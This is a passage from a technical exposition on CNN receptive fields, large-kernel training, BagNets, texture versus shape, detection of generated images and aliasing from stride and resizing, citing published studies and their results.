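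"Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" (Luo et al., 2016) tried to give pixels far from the centre of the receptive field more influence by starting training with smaller weights at the centre of each kernel and larger ones around it. In a few cases the CIFAR-10 network trained 30% faster, but the benefit was not consistent.

How far the field grows seems to depend on the task. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) studies models that predict a whole curve from some of its points. In models that could use the entire input, the effective field stayed wide on periodic curves but shrank when only nearby points were informative. In *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution* (Lan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a convolutional network learned to simulate the growth of crystal grains. Its measured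 field was local, as expected for a process in which each point depends on its surroundings.

The square-root rule does not hold for all trained networks. In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021), Kim, Choi and colleagues fitted Gaussians to the gradients of PyTorch's ImageNet networks on photographs of birds.

| Network | Full field (pixels) | Fitted standard deviation (pixels) | ImageNet accuracy |
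|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 435 | 74–77 | 69.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 96–97 | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 62–65 | 76.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 60–61 | 77.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 59–61 | 78.3% |

The full field more than triples from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, while the effective field stays about the same. The images were only 224 pixels wide, which makes very wide fields hard to measure, but the method could register a wider effective field than these, as it did for ResNet-34. ResNet-34 has the widest effective field in the table and the second-lowest accuracy, so a wide effective field does not guarantee a better classifier.

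### Large kernels

The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of layers, but roughly in proportion to the kernel width. Doubling it therefore takes four times as many layers, or kernels about twice as wide. A single 31×31 kernel with equal weights has a standard deviation of 8.9 pixels. Matching that with 3×3 kernels takes 120 layers, which have a full receptive field 241 pixels wide. If each kernel filters only one feature map, the large kernel has 961 weights and the 120 small ones have 1,080 in total, but the deep stack also needs many more steps to mix the maps.

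Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, used this argument to design RepLKNet. Its large kernels are depthwise, so the 1×1 convolutions that mix the feature maps account for most of the arithmetic. Widening the kernels in its four stages from 3 to 31, 29, 27 and 13 increased the number of operations by 18.6% and the number of weights by 10.4%.

"Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31" compared effective fields using 50 photographs enlarged to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. It measured the smallest central area of the image whose pixels accounted for a given share of the influence on the middle of the last feature map. RepLKNet-13 is a version of the paper's RepLKNet network with 13×13 kernels throughout.

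| Network | Area with 50% of the influence | Area with 99% |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 3.9% | 34.4% |
| RepLKNet-13 | 30.2% | 96.3% |
| RepLKNet-31 | 43.2% | 98.6% |

These areas cannot be compared with Luo's figures, because Ding, Zhang and colleagues dropped negative gradients and took the logarithm of the sums, which gives weak outer pixels more weight. The gap between the two kinds of network is still very large.

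The wider fields helped most in tasks that need context. Going from 3×3 to the largest kernels raised RepLKNet's ImageNet accuracy by 0.96 points, with nearly all of the gain reached by 13×13. On ADE20K, where the network labels every pixel of a scene, the score (the average overlap between predicted and true regions) rose by 3.12 points and was still improving at 31×31. Larger kernels helped even in the last stage of MobileNet V2, where the feature map is 7×7 and the units already had very large receptive fields. Using 13×13 kernels there raised the score on street scenes from 72.3 to 74.6.

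Dilation is a poor substitute for a larger kernel. A 3×3 kernel with dilation 6 spans the same area as a 13×13 kernel but uses only nine of its 169 positions. MobileNet V2 reached 51.2% accuracy with the dilated kernels and 72.5% with the full ones.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *More ConvNets in the 2020s*, built SLaK, which replaces each 51×51 kernel with a 51×5 and a 5×51 kernel side by side. SLaK's strongest gradients spread over a much larger region than ConvNeXt's. *PeLK* (2024) found that full square kernels beat these strips, and reduced the number of parameters by sharing weights in the outer part of the kernel. In *UniRepLKNet* (Ding et al., 2024), a modest number of large kernels provide the wide field, while 3×3 kernels add depth and extract finer patterns. *UniConvNet* (2025) combines 7×7, 9×9 and 11×11 kernels to widen the effective field and keep it roughly Gaussian.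 *PFGNet* (2026), a video-prediction network, adapts the size of the field to each pixel, on the grounds that large kernels waste computation in uniform regions.

Large kernels run more slowly than their operation count suggests. On 64×64 feature maps, PyTorch took 70 milliseconds to run a stack of 24 depthwise layers with 3×3 kernels and 3,090 milliseconds with 31×31 kernels. Ding, Zhang and colleagues wrote their own implementation, which cut the 31×31 time to 432 milliseconds. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WBMM*, attribute the slowdown to memory access, since each output reads values from many separate rows. They divide the map into windows and process each window with one matrix multiplication. With 14×14 windows, this ran faster than an ordinary 5×5 depthwise convolution. Values in different windows cannot mix in that step, so the network needs additional 3×3 convolutions to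 connect them.

### Why large kernels are hard to train

Enlarging the kernels without changing anything else often makes a network less accurate. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained the smallest ConvNeXt for 120 epochs (passes through the training images) with several kernel sizes. Accuracy was 81.0% with the original 7×7 kernels, 80.5% with kernels of up to 31×31, and 80.3% with kernels of up to 61×61.

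RepLKNet avoids the loss by training a small kernel in parallel with each large one and merging the two afterwards. With this method, the 31×31 version of ConvNeXt reached 81.5%, but larger kernels brought no further gain. SLaK's strips also reached 81.5%, at 51×51. Setting 40% of the weights to zero and adding more feature maps raised that to 81.6%. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggested that huge kernels stop capturing local detail. ConvNeXt's first layer reduces a 224-pixel image to a 56×56 map, so a 51×51 kernel covers almost all of it.

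In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a cause in the training algorithm. Most of these networks train with Adam or a similar adaptive optimizer, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. Every weight therefore moves by about the learning rate $\eta$ per step, whether its gradient is large or small.

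The gradient of the training loss $L$ with respect to the weight at position $p$ in a kernel has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w(p)} = \mu \sum_u \delta(u) + \sum_u \delta(u)\,\tilde{x}(u+p).$$

Here $\delta(u)$ is the gradient of the loss at output position $u$, $\mu$ is the mean of the input map, and $\tilde{x}$ is the input's deviation from that mean. The first term is the same for every weight in the kernel. After a ReLU the inputs are never negative, so $\mu$ is usually well above zero and this term can dominate. All $k^2$ weights then move by $\eta$ in the same direction.

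The sum of the kernel's weights moves by $k^2\eta$. Ding, Jiang and colleagues define the kernel's mean as this sum divided by $k$, which is the kernel's component along the direction in which all weights are equal. The mean therefore moves by $k\eta$, $k$ times as far as a single parameter would. They call this mean amplification. For a 31×31 kernel, one step can shift the output 961 times as far as for a 1×1 kernel. The learning rate may have to fall as $1/k^2$ to keep training stable, so the kernel learns its actual pattern slowly.

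Their remedy, DCT-Rep, stores each kernel as a weighted sum of $k^2$ fixed cosine patterns, the basis of the discrete cosine transform, and trains the coefficients. The first pattern is flat and each of the others sums to zero, so only one coefficient affects the kernel's mean, and it moves by $\eta$ like any other coefficient. After training, the coefficients are converted back into an ordinary kernel, so the finished network needs no extra computation to run.

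| Task and network | Ordinary training | DCT-Rep |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, ConvNeXt-T with kernels up to 31×31 | 80.43% | 81.22% |
| ImageNet accuracy, ViT-S/16 (a transformer) | 76.71% | 77.14% |
| Object detection on COCO, ConvNeXt-T, average precision | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Scene labelling on ADE20K, ConvNeXt-T, average overlap | 43.54 | 44.75 |

The transformer benefits because its first layer is in effect a 16×16 kernel. In a deblurring network, the gain grew from 0.05 decibels with 3×3 kernels to 0.40 decibels with 17×17 kernels, and the version with 17×17 kernels improved 96% of the test images.

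Further experiments support the proposed mechanism. In a network that enlarges images, DCT-Rep had an advantage with all four adaptive optimizers tested but not with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not rescale each weight's update. Batch normalisation after the kernel subtracts most of the shift, and it let the ordinary version train at 45 to 64 times the learning rate. This probably explains why Liu, Chen and colleagues found batch normalisation crucial in SLaK.

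Mean amplification can't be the only difficulty, though. Ding, Zhang and colleagues trained their MobileNet V2 networks with SGD, and going from 3×3 to 13×13 kernels without skip connections still cut accuracy from 68.7% to 54.0%. Even with skip connections, a parallel 3×3 kernel added 0.7 points. DCT-Rep's 81.22% on ConvNeXt is also slightly below the 81.5% that Liu, Chen and colleagues got with parallel kernels, although the figures come from separate experiments. In the image-enlarging network, where Ding, Jiang and colleagues compared the methods directly, DCT-Rep matched the best parallel-kernel designs and trained faster.

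### What average gradients can miss

The size of an effective field depends on how its edge is defined. Luo and colleagues take one standard deviation as the radius in their theory, but in their experiments they count every pixel with more than 4.55% of the central pixel's value, which for a Gaussian gives a radius of about 2.5 standard deviations. Lan and colleagues use a cut-off of 1% of the maximum, which gives about 3.0 standard deviations. For the stack of twenty 3×3 layers, these three definitions give radii of 3.7, 9.1 and 11.1 pixels.

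The result also depends on the images and the training run. *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator* (2020) found that, in a network that estimates radar reflectivity from satellite images, the field stayed within 53×53 pixels but varied with the sample, the output pixel and the random seed used in training.

A more serious limitation is that a gradient describes the response to a very small change. In a network without ReLUs this is enough, because the gradients are the same for every image. With ReLUs they are not. If a pattern changes the image from $x$ to $x + d$, the output $y$ changes by

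$$y(x+d) - y(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla y(x + t\,d) \cdot d \; dt.$$

The integral covers all the images between the original, $x$, and the altered one, $x + d$. The effective receptive field uses only the gradients at ordinary images, so it leaves out any unit that is off for those images but turns on partway to $x + d$.

An effective field measured by averaging gradients over images can miss pixels that matter. The detector for white 3×3 squares described earlier is an extreme case. Its ReLU is off for every black-and-white image without the square, so the gradient is zero at all 25 pixels. Averaged over such images, the detector has no effective field, yet it detects its pattern perfectly. If a later unit gives this detector a large weight near the edge of the later unit's field, the measured influence of that edge will be close to zero, but a white square there will greatly change the later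 unit's output. A backdoor trigger could also change the output greatly from a region with little measured influence, since ordinary images do not contain the trigger.

Low pixel influence can make a pattern harder, but not impossible, to learn. Kim and colleagues found a checkerboard of strong and weak pixels in ResNets, which arises when a kernel of odd width has a stride of 2. With a kernel of width 3, every second pixel falls into two windows and the others into only one. They trained networks to tell whether an 8×8 square at a random place in a photograph was black or red. Changing the kernels to even out the pixels' influence reduced the average time ResNet-101 took to pass 90% accuracy from 28 epochs to 10. Both versions eventually exceeded 99%. But an 8×8 square always covers some strong pixels, so this doesn't test a pattern made only of weak ones.

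Adversarial patches offer some evidence about how much distant pixels count. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019), a patch in a fixed position corrupted a plain convolutional network's labels only near the patch, which is consistent with a small effective field. In networks with added modules for gathering context, the errors spread to regions far from the patch. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019) describes patches that touch no object but still stop a detector from finding any object of a chosen category. Neither result shows that the patches worked through pixels with low average gradients, because networks that use context may also have wide effective fields on ordinary images. A direct test would measure the effective field on clean images, then train the network to respond to a pattern placed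 outside it.

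## The largest pattern one unit can recognise

A single unit cannot recognise a pattern wider than its receptive field. But a network's answer combines the outputs of many units, and how it combines them determines whether the whole network has the same limit.

### Averaging the scores of small windows

Suppose a network gives every $r \times r$ window of an image a score for some class and then averages the scores:

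$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(w_i).$$

Here $w_i$ is the content of window $i$, $N$ is the number of windows, and $f$ is the function the network has learned. The order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter, so $S$ depends only on which windows occur in the image and how often. Two images with the same collection of windows therefore get the same score, however the network is trained.

The earlier example had two white dots in the same row on a black background. If the dots are now $d$ pixels apart, a window can contain both only if $d + 1 \le r$, so they fit when $r = 7$ and $d = 4$. A unit can test for exactly this spacing with a weight of 1 at two positions four pixels apart, −1 everywhere else, a bias of −1 and a ReLU. In a black-and-white image, it outputs 1 if both dots are in place, and 0 if either is missing or any other pixel in the window is white.

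With $d = 20$, every 7-pixel window contains at most one dot. Along the row, each dot appears in seven windows, once in each position, and all the other windows are black. The same is true with $d = 30$, so the average score is the same. The only exception is near the border of the image, where a dot falls into fewer windows or into windows that contain padding.

The average can still depend on a pattern wider than a window if the pattern has no gap. A white line 50 pixels long contains 44 all-white windows along its row, and a line of 30 pixels contains 24, so the score can depend on the length of a line that is too long to fit in any window. However, the score cannot be used to tell how a total length is divided between two lines. Lines of 10 and 50 pixels, well apart, contain 4 + 44 = 48 all-white windows, and two lines of 30 pixels contain 24 + 24 = 48. Both images also have the same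 windows at the ends of their lines, so they get the same score.

The field width a network needs depends on the task. The network in *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator* works on a 3-kilometre grid, so its field of at most 53 pixels covers up to about 160 kilometres. Its designers found its depth suitable for summer thunderstorms, but thought that hurricanes and large weather fronts would probably need a deeper network.

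### What the later layers can add

Many networks average features rather than scores, and then apply a linear classifier. Applying the classifier to the averaged features gives the same result as applying it to each window's features and averaging the scores, so the argument covers any network that ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, with $r$ as the receptive field of the last convolutional units. In ResNet-50 that field is wider than a standard image, so the limit has little practical effect.

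A nonlinear classifier after the average can register that two distant parts are both present. Suppose one averaged feature is proportional to the number of red dots, $a$, and another to the number of blue dots, $b$. A linear score such as $a + b$ is the same for two red dots as for one of each colour. A few units with ReLUs can instead compute

$$a - \max(0,\, a - b),$$

which equals the smaller of the two counts and is above zero only if both colours are present. But this is still a function of $a$ and $b$ alone, so moving the dots around has no effect on it.

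A fully connected layer on the unpooled feature map can register placement as well, because it has a separate weight for every position. For example, one of its units could have a weight of 1 for the red-dot detector at one position, a weight of 1 for the blue-dot detector at another, and a bias of −1. After a ReLU, it outputs 1 only if both dots are in those places. Recognising the same arrangement anywhere in the image takes one such unit for each location. Without the ReLU, the two contributions would just add up, so the red dot would have the same effect wherever the blue one was. The limit still holds, because the fully connected unit's receptive field covers everything it reads.

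### BagNets

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets, which average the scores of small windows. The name comes from older bag-of-features models, which classified images by counting local features and ignoring their positions. The best of those older models had reached 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, meaning that the correct label was among the five highest-scoring classes for 75% of images.

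A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with a few strides changed and most of its 3×3 convolutions replaced by 1×1 convolutions, which do not widen the receptive field. By the formula for receptive fields, five 3×3 convolutions give a 33-pixel field if strides of 2 separate the last four, since they add 2, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels to an initial field of one pixel. Without the last convolution the field is 17 pixels, and without the last two it is 9. Brendel and Bethge trained networks with these three field sizes. The network computes 2,048 features for each window, uses a linear classifier to turn them into class scores, and averages the scores over the image. According to the documentation of their code, *bag of local features models*, this is equivalent to cutting the image into patches, although the user feeds in the whole image.

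Top-5 accuracy was 87.6% with 33-pixel windows and 80.5% with 17-pixel windows, each of which covers 0.6% of a 224-pixel image. The 17-pixel result is about the same as that of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Accuracy was lower still with 9-pixel windows. The networks were slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570, because they shrink their feature maps less.

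The highest-scoring windows show how this is possible. BagNets recognised a tench, a large fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. They recognised book jackets by their lettering, and so confused them with printed T-shirts. The strength of each window's score mattered surprisingly little. When Brendel and Bethge replaced every score in BagNet-33 with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 if it didn't, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4% of the original for some thresholds. The network could classify most images just by counting the windows that scored above the threshold for each class.

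Brendel and Bethge then asked whether ordinary networks work in a similar way. Scrambling an image without changing its collection of overlapping windows is difficult, so they used a texture-synthesis algorithm, which generates a new image with nearly the same feature statistics but a different layout. VGG-16 classified 90.1% of the original images correctly and 79.4% of the scrambled ones, many of which are hard for people to recognise. The algorithm matches statistics of a network's hidden layers, which may make this test easier for VGG-16 than a neutral scrambling. It also fails for ResNets and DenseNets, for reasons that were not well understood.

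A second test applies to any network. If $\ell$ is the score of a class and $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$ are changes to separate parts of an image $x$, more than $r$ pixels apart, a BagNet satisfies

$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big).$$

If a network simply adds up the evidence from separate parts of an image, masking all the parts together has the same effect as masking each one alone and adding up the effects. Such a network can score five loose wheels higher as a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle, because the frame and saddle don't change how much each wheel adds to the score. Brendel and Bethge masked about a quarter of each image in a grid of squares and measured how closely the effect of masking the squares together matched the sum of their separate effects. VGG-16 showed little interaction between parts more than 30 pixels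 apart, although its last units have receptive fields 212 pixels wide. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction.

Ordinary networks also relied on many of the same parts of the image as BagNets. Masking 100 patches of 8×8 pixels selected using the 17-pixel BagNet lowered VGG-16's average probability for its leading class to 0.15. Masking patches selected by four standard methods that analyse VGG-16 directly lowered it to between 0.16 and 0.37, depending on the method. For ResNet-152, masking the patches selected using the BagNet lowered the probability to 0.37.

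The case that ordinary networks are close to bags of local features is good for VGG-16 and weaker for deeper networks. BagNets establish more firmly that small windows contain enough information to classify most of ImageNet. Training on ImageNet therefore does little to make a network learn wide arrangements, even if its receptive fields are wide enough. A network limited to small windows can also be useful in itself, and Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) used such networks as the basis of a defence against adversarial patches.

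### Texture and shape

In related research, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested people and networks on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People almost always named the shape, while four networks tended to name the texture, according to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with randomised textures. According to *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), these networks relied more on shape and were more robust to image corruption.

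*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the first finding. It points out that the texture in the mixed images often included recognisable pieces of an object's outline. It also notes that the texture covered the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage in any network that adds up local evidence. The people in the original study answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

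In their own test, they removed one kind of information at a time. They used 800 images in 16 categories. In one version, they cut each image into a 3×3 or 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces. In another, they smoothed away the texture but kept the edges. Twenty people saw the images for 200 milliseconds each. The table gives their accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

| | Shuffled 3×3 | Shuffled 6×6 | Texture smoothed |
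|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 |
| ViT (a transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 |
| CLIP ViT (trained on images with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

Smoothing the texture did far less damage than the finer shuffle, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same receptive fields, so the large difference between them must come from training. The same architecture also relied more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial and satellite images.

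The drop in the 6×6 column does not show that a network uses arrangements wider than the pieces. The pieces are about 37 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel window fits inside one in only five horizontal positions. Across the image, 30 of 192 horizontal positions avoid a seam, which in two dimensions leaves about 2% of the windows intact. Even BagNet-33, which ignores layout completely, would therefore lose nearly all its original windows. The 3×3 shuffle leaves 43% intact, so it is the better test of large-scale layout. It barely affected people or the better-trained networks, but the images may have been easy, since most were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence.

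Some of the disagreement is about the words "texture" and "shape". A 33-pixel window can contain an eye or a beak, which Burgert and colleagues would call local shape. "You can think of texture as shape at a fine scale," the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte told Quanta Magazine. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that depends heavily on arrangements a few dozen pixels wide, and both show that training can change this dependence without changing the receptive field.

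### Small fields for detecting generated images

For some tasks, a small receptive field is an advantage. Image generators can produce a convincing face but leave small errors in hair or along edges, and different generators may share these errors even if their faces look different overall. In *What makes fake images detectable?*, Chai, Bau and colleagues (2020) cut off the Xception network after its first few blocks, so that each prediction of real or fake depended on only a small patch, and averaged the predictions. They trained it on faces from one generator and tested it on faces from others. The table gives average precision, which is 100% if every fake image gets a higher score than every real one.

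| Receptive field (pixels) | Gaussian mixture generator | StyleGAN, new set of faces | StyleGAN2, new set of faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 76.21 | 81.35 | 77.40 |
| 43 | 91.38 | 90.12 | 90.85 |
| 91 | 80.96 | 92.91 | 91.45 |
| 187 | 42.82 | 95.85 | 90.62 |
| 263 | 48.92 | 93.09 | 89.08 |
| Full Xception | 40.98 | 85.69 | 74.33 |

The shortened networks also have far fewer weights than the full network. To separate the effect of weights from that of field size, Chai and colleagues added two blocks with 1×1 convolutions to the 43-pixel network, which increased its weights but not its receptive field. Its average precision on StyleGAN2 fell only from 90.85% to 89.43%, so the number of weights probably isn't the main reason the full network does worse. On images from another generator, Glow, however, a full network trained with blurred and compressed images did best.

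*Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World* (Cavia, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024) reduced the receptive field to 9×9 pixels in LaDeDa, a ResNet-50 altered in much the same way as a BagNet. LaDeDa reached an average precision of 98.9% across 16 generators, compared with 94.9% for the method of Chai and colleagues. On images from social media it reached only 79.9%, which rose to 93.7% after retraining on images from Reddit. Combining its scores with those of a CLIP-based detector, which uses the content of the whole image, added at least 3 points, so the small windows had missed some useful information.

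Some of the high scores came from a flaw in the data. In common training sets, the real photographs are JPEG files, which lose fine detail in compression, while the generated images are not compressed. When Cavia and colleagues lightly compressed the generated images in one test set, LaDeDa's accuracy fell from 100% to 52.9%. Chai and colleagues were careful to process both kinds of image identically. When they deliberately used different file formats, a full ResNet-18's average precision on StyleGAN2 rose from 52% to 100%.

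*Look Closer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) crops the image instead of altering the network. On generated faces, a detector given one random 64×64 crop, a sixteenth of the image, was 98.78% accurate, compared with 99.01% for one given the whole image. On GenImage, a collection of images from eight generators, the version given up to 64 crops per image was 95.40% accurate with a ResNet-50, compared with 75.06% for the whole-image version. An Xception network was more accurate with 64-pixel crops (95.21%) than with 32-pixel crops (94.30%) or 128-pixel crops (91.45%).

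These gains are uncertain, and the small window may not be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues warn that they chose the checkpoint behind the 95.40% by its score on the test images, and that they could not fully reconstruct how they had chosen the others. With the same kind of crops, accuracy was only 72.40% when they trained the ResNet-50 on the average over each image instead of on each crop separately. LaDeDa trains on the average and works well, but its windows are much smaller, so it is unclear when separate training is necessary. On Chameleon, a set of especially realistic images, the best version of the crop-based detector missed 62% of the generated images.

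### Wide patterns made of fine detail

Averaging prevents a network from recognising wide arrangements, but it makes the network very sensitive to fine patterns that repeat across the image. Suppose a faint checkerboard of single pixels covers a 224-pixel image, and a network reads the image in separate 4×4 windows. The checkerboard looks the same in every window. If it raises a detector's output by only a tenth of the standard deviation that the output has on ordinary images, one window provides almost no evidence of it. But there are 56 × 56 = 3,136 windows, and if their outputs vary independently, the standard deviation of the average output is 56 times smaller. The checkerboard then raises the average by 5.6 standard deviations, which is easy to detect. Neighbouring windows in real photographs are not independent, so the actual gain is smaller.

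This is how a network with small fields could respond to an image-wide checkerboard used as a backdoor trigger. Detectors of generated images benefit from the same effect. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy rose from 87.33% with one crop per image to 92.45% with 16 and 93.02% with 64, then levelled off. On a set of mostly diffusion-generated images, Cavia and colleagues got 96.3% accuracy by averaging all the windows and 88.9% by using only the most suspicious one.

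The average depends on how much of the image the pattern covers, but not on the pattern's outline. If the checkerboard fills only half the windows, the average rises half as much, whether those windows form the left side of the image, the right side or scattered small squares.

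## How stride and image resizing erase small details

A faint checkerboard can raise a network's average score only if it reaches the network's filters. Resizing can remove it before the first layer, and a stride can remove it later. Both steps reduce the number of positions. They may skip some positions entirely, or use them all but produce the same numbers for different patterns.

### Gaps between kernels

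A layer skips some input positions whenever its stride $s$ is larger than its kernel width $k$. In two dimensions, it uses only a fraction $(k/s)^2$ of the positions. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* calls these gaps "holes".

In the original ResNet-50, the first block of stages 2, 3 and 4 begins with a 1×1 convolution with stride 2, which reads only one unit in four. The skip connection around the same block also has a 1×1 convolution with stride 2, which reads the same units. The other three quarters of the feature map therefore have no effect on the output, and computing them is wasted work.

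No pixel of the image drops out this way, because the remaining units have wide, overlapping receptive fields.

| Start of | Receptive field of each unit (pixels) | Distance between the units that the layer reads (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 2 | 35 | 8 |
| Stage 3 | 99 | 16 |
| Stage 4 | 291 | 32 |

At the start of stage 2, every pixel not near the border lies in the receptive fields of at least four remaining units along each axis, or at least sixteen in all. Pixels would be missed only if the fields were narrower than the spacing between units. This happens on the route that uses every skip connection, where the final units have 11-pixel fields spaced 32 pixels apart and cover only 12% of the image. The other pixels can affect the final units only through the 3×3 convolutions.

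PyTorch's version applies the stride in the 3×3 convolution, whose windows overlap, so it uses every unit. This may partly explain why it is slightly more accurate.

A layer can miss a pattern even when it reads every pixel. The earlier detector for white 3×3 squares has a 5×5 kernel and outputs 1 only at the position where the square is in the middle of its window. With a stride of 2, its windows still overlap, but it skips three out of four positions and so misses three out of four squares. Azulay and Weiss (2018) use a detector of this kind in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* to explain why networks react to tiny shifts of the image.

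### Aliasing

According to the sampling theorem from signal processing, evenly spaced samples can record a repeating pattern only if there are more than two samples per repeat. Stripes one pixel wide repeat every two pixels, so taking every second pixel gives only one sample per repeat, which is too few.

With too few samples, a fine pattern can look like a coarse one. The row 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, … repeats every three pixels. Taking every second value gives the same sequence, but its values are two pixels apart in the original row, so the pattern seems to repeat every six pixels.

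A fine pattern can also disappear. Suppose the pixels in a row alternate between one step brighter and one step darker than mid-grey, written as +1, −1, +1, −1. The table shows three ways of halving this row and, for comparison, two plain rows. For the last column, we subtract from each value its right-hand neighbour and keep every second result.

| Row | Every second value | Mean of each pair | Difference, then every second value |
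|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | +1, +1 | 0, 0 | +2, +2 |
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1, +1 | +1, +1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Sampling alone makes the row of alternating bright and dark pixels identical to a plain bright row, and averaging makes it identical to a plain grey row. No later layer can then distinguish the identical rows. The difference filter turns the alternating row into a strong, steady signal that survives the sampling, but gives zero for both plain rows.

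A convolution with stride 2 applies its kernel before it discards outputs, so the stride removes a fine pattern only if no filter in that layer or an earlier one has already encoded it.

A strided convolution can keep all the information in its input if it has enough kernels. For example, four 2×2 kernels with stride 2 can each copy a different pixel of the window. Applied to a greyscale image, they produce four maps, each half the width and height of the original, that together contain every pixel value.

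Averaging can erase an alternating pattern even after a filter has detected it at full resolution. The differences in the alternating row are +2, −2, +2, −2, and their mean is again zero. If a ReLU is applied before the averaging, they become 2, 0, 2, 0, with a mean of 1. The network needs a nonlinear step between the filter and the average to turn a rapidly alternating signal into a steady one.

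### Why small shifts matter

If the alternating row starts with −1 instead, the sampled differences are both −2, and a ReLU sets them to zero. Shifting the pattern by one pixel therefore hides it from this filter. A second filter with the opposite signs would detect it, but the network has to learn that filter too.

Blurring the filter's output before sampling solves the problem in this example. A blur with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ turns 2, 0, 2, 0 into 1, 1, 1, 1, so sampling every second value gives 1 wherever the pattern starts. The blur must come after the filter, because applying it directly to +1, −1, +1, −1 gives zero everywhere.

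Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, added such blurs to standard networks. He split max pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then sampling, and put the blur between them. In his example, ordinary max pooling over pairs turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1, but it turns the same row shifted by one position into 1, 1, 1, 1. With the blur, the outputs are much closer, at 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one. For a convolution with a stride, the blur goes after the ReLU.

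On ImageNet, Zhang measured how often a network gave the same answer for two shifted copies of an image. Adding a blur two units wide to ResNet-50 raised this consistency by 0.8 percentage points, and a blur five units wide raised it by 2.1 points. Switching to the much deeper ResNet-101 raised it by only 0.6 points. The blurs also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which surprised Zhang because blurring removes information.

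Blurring made more difference when the network had not seen shifted images in training. A VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 without shifts classified shifted copies of an image the same way 88.1% of the time, and a blur seven units wide raised this consistency to 98.1%. When Zhang trained on shifted images, the same blur raised consistency from 96.6% to 98.8% but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 93.2%.

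Azulay and Weiss tested six trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs each, moving or enlarging the content by one pixel. When they shrank a photograph and placed it on a black background, a one-pixel shift could change the network's answer almost 30% of the time. With ordinary crops, like those used in training, the PyTorch networks changed their answers only 6 to 7% of the time. Azulay and Weiss also trained classifiers on the early layers. These changed their answers less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth.

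With an effective stride of 32, a shift moves the final feature map by a whole number of units only if it is a multiple of 32 pixels in both directions, which is true of one shift in 1,024. Azulay and Weiss found that for all other shifts, whether a network's answer stays the same depends on what the network has learned. The answers hardly ever changed for photographs that closely resembled the training images, but changed up to about 30% of the time for unusual ones.

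Zhang's blurs reduced this sensitivity but did not remove it. Shifting a small photograph on a plain background by one pixel still changed the network's answer about 15% of the time. Azulay and Weiss explain this with the example of a single bright pixel. After a five-wide blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, sampling every second value gives either 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, depending on where the pixel was. Both sum to 8, so their averages are the same, but a unit that responds only to values above 5 detects the pixel only in the second case.

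This could also be part of why the 3×3 backdoor trigger failed when Li and colleagues moved it by two or three pixels, although the models had probably also learned to respond to it in one place.

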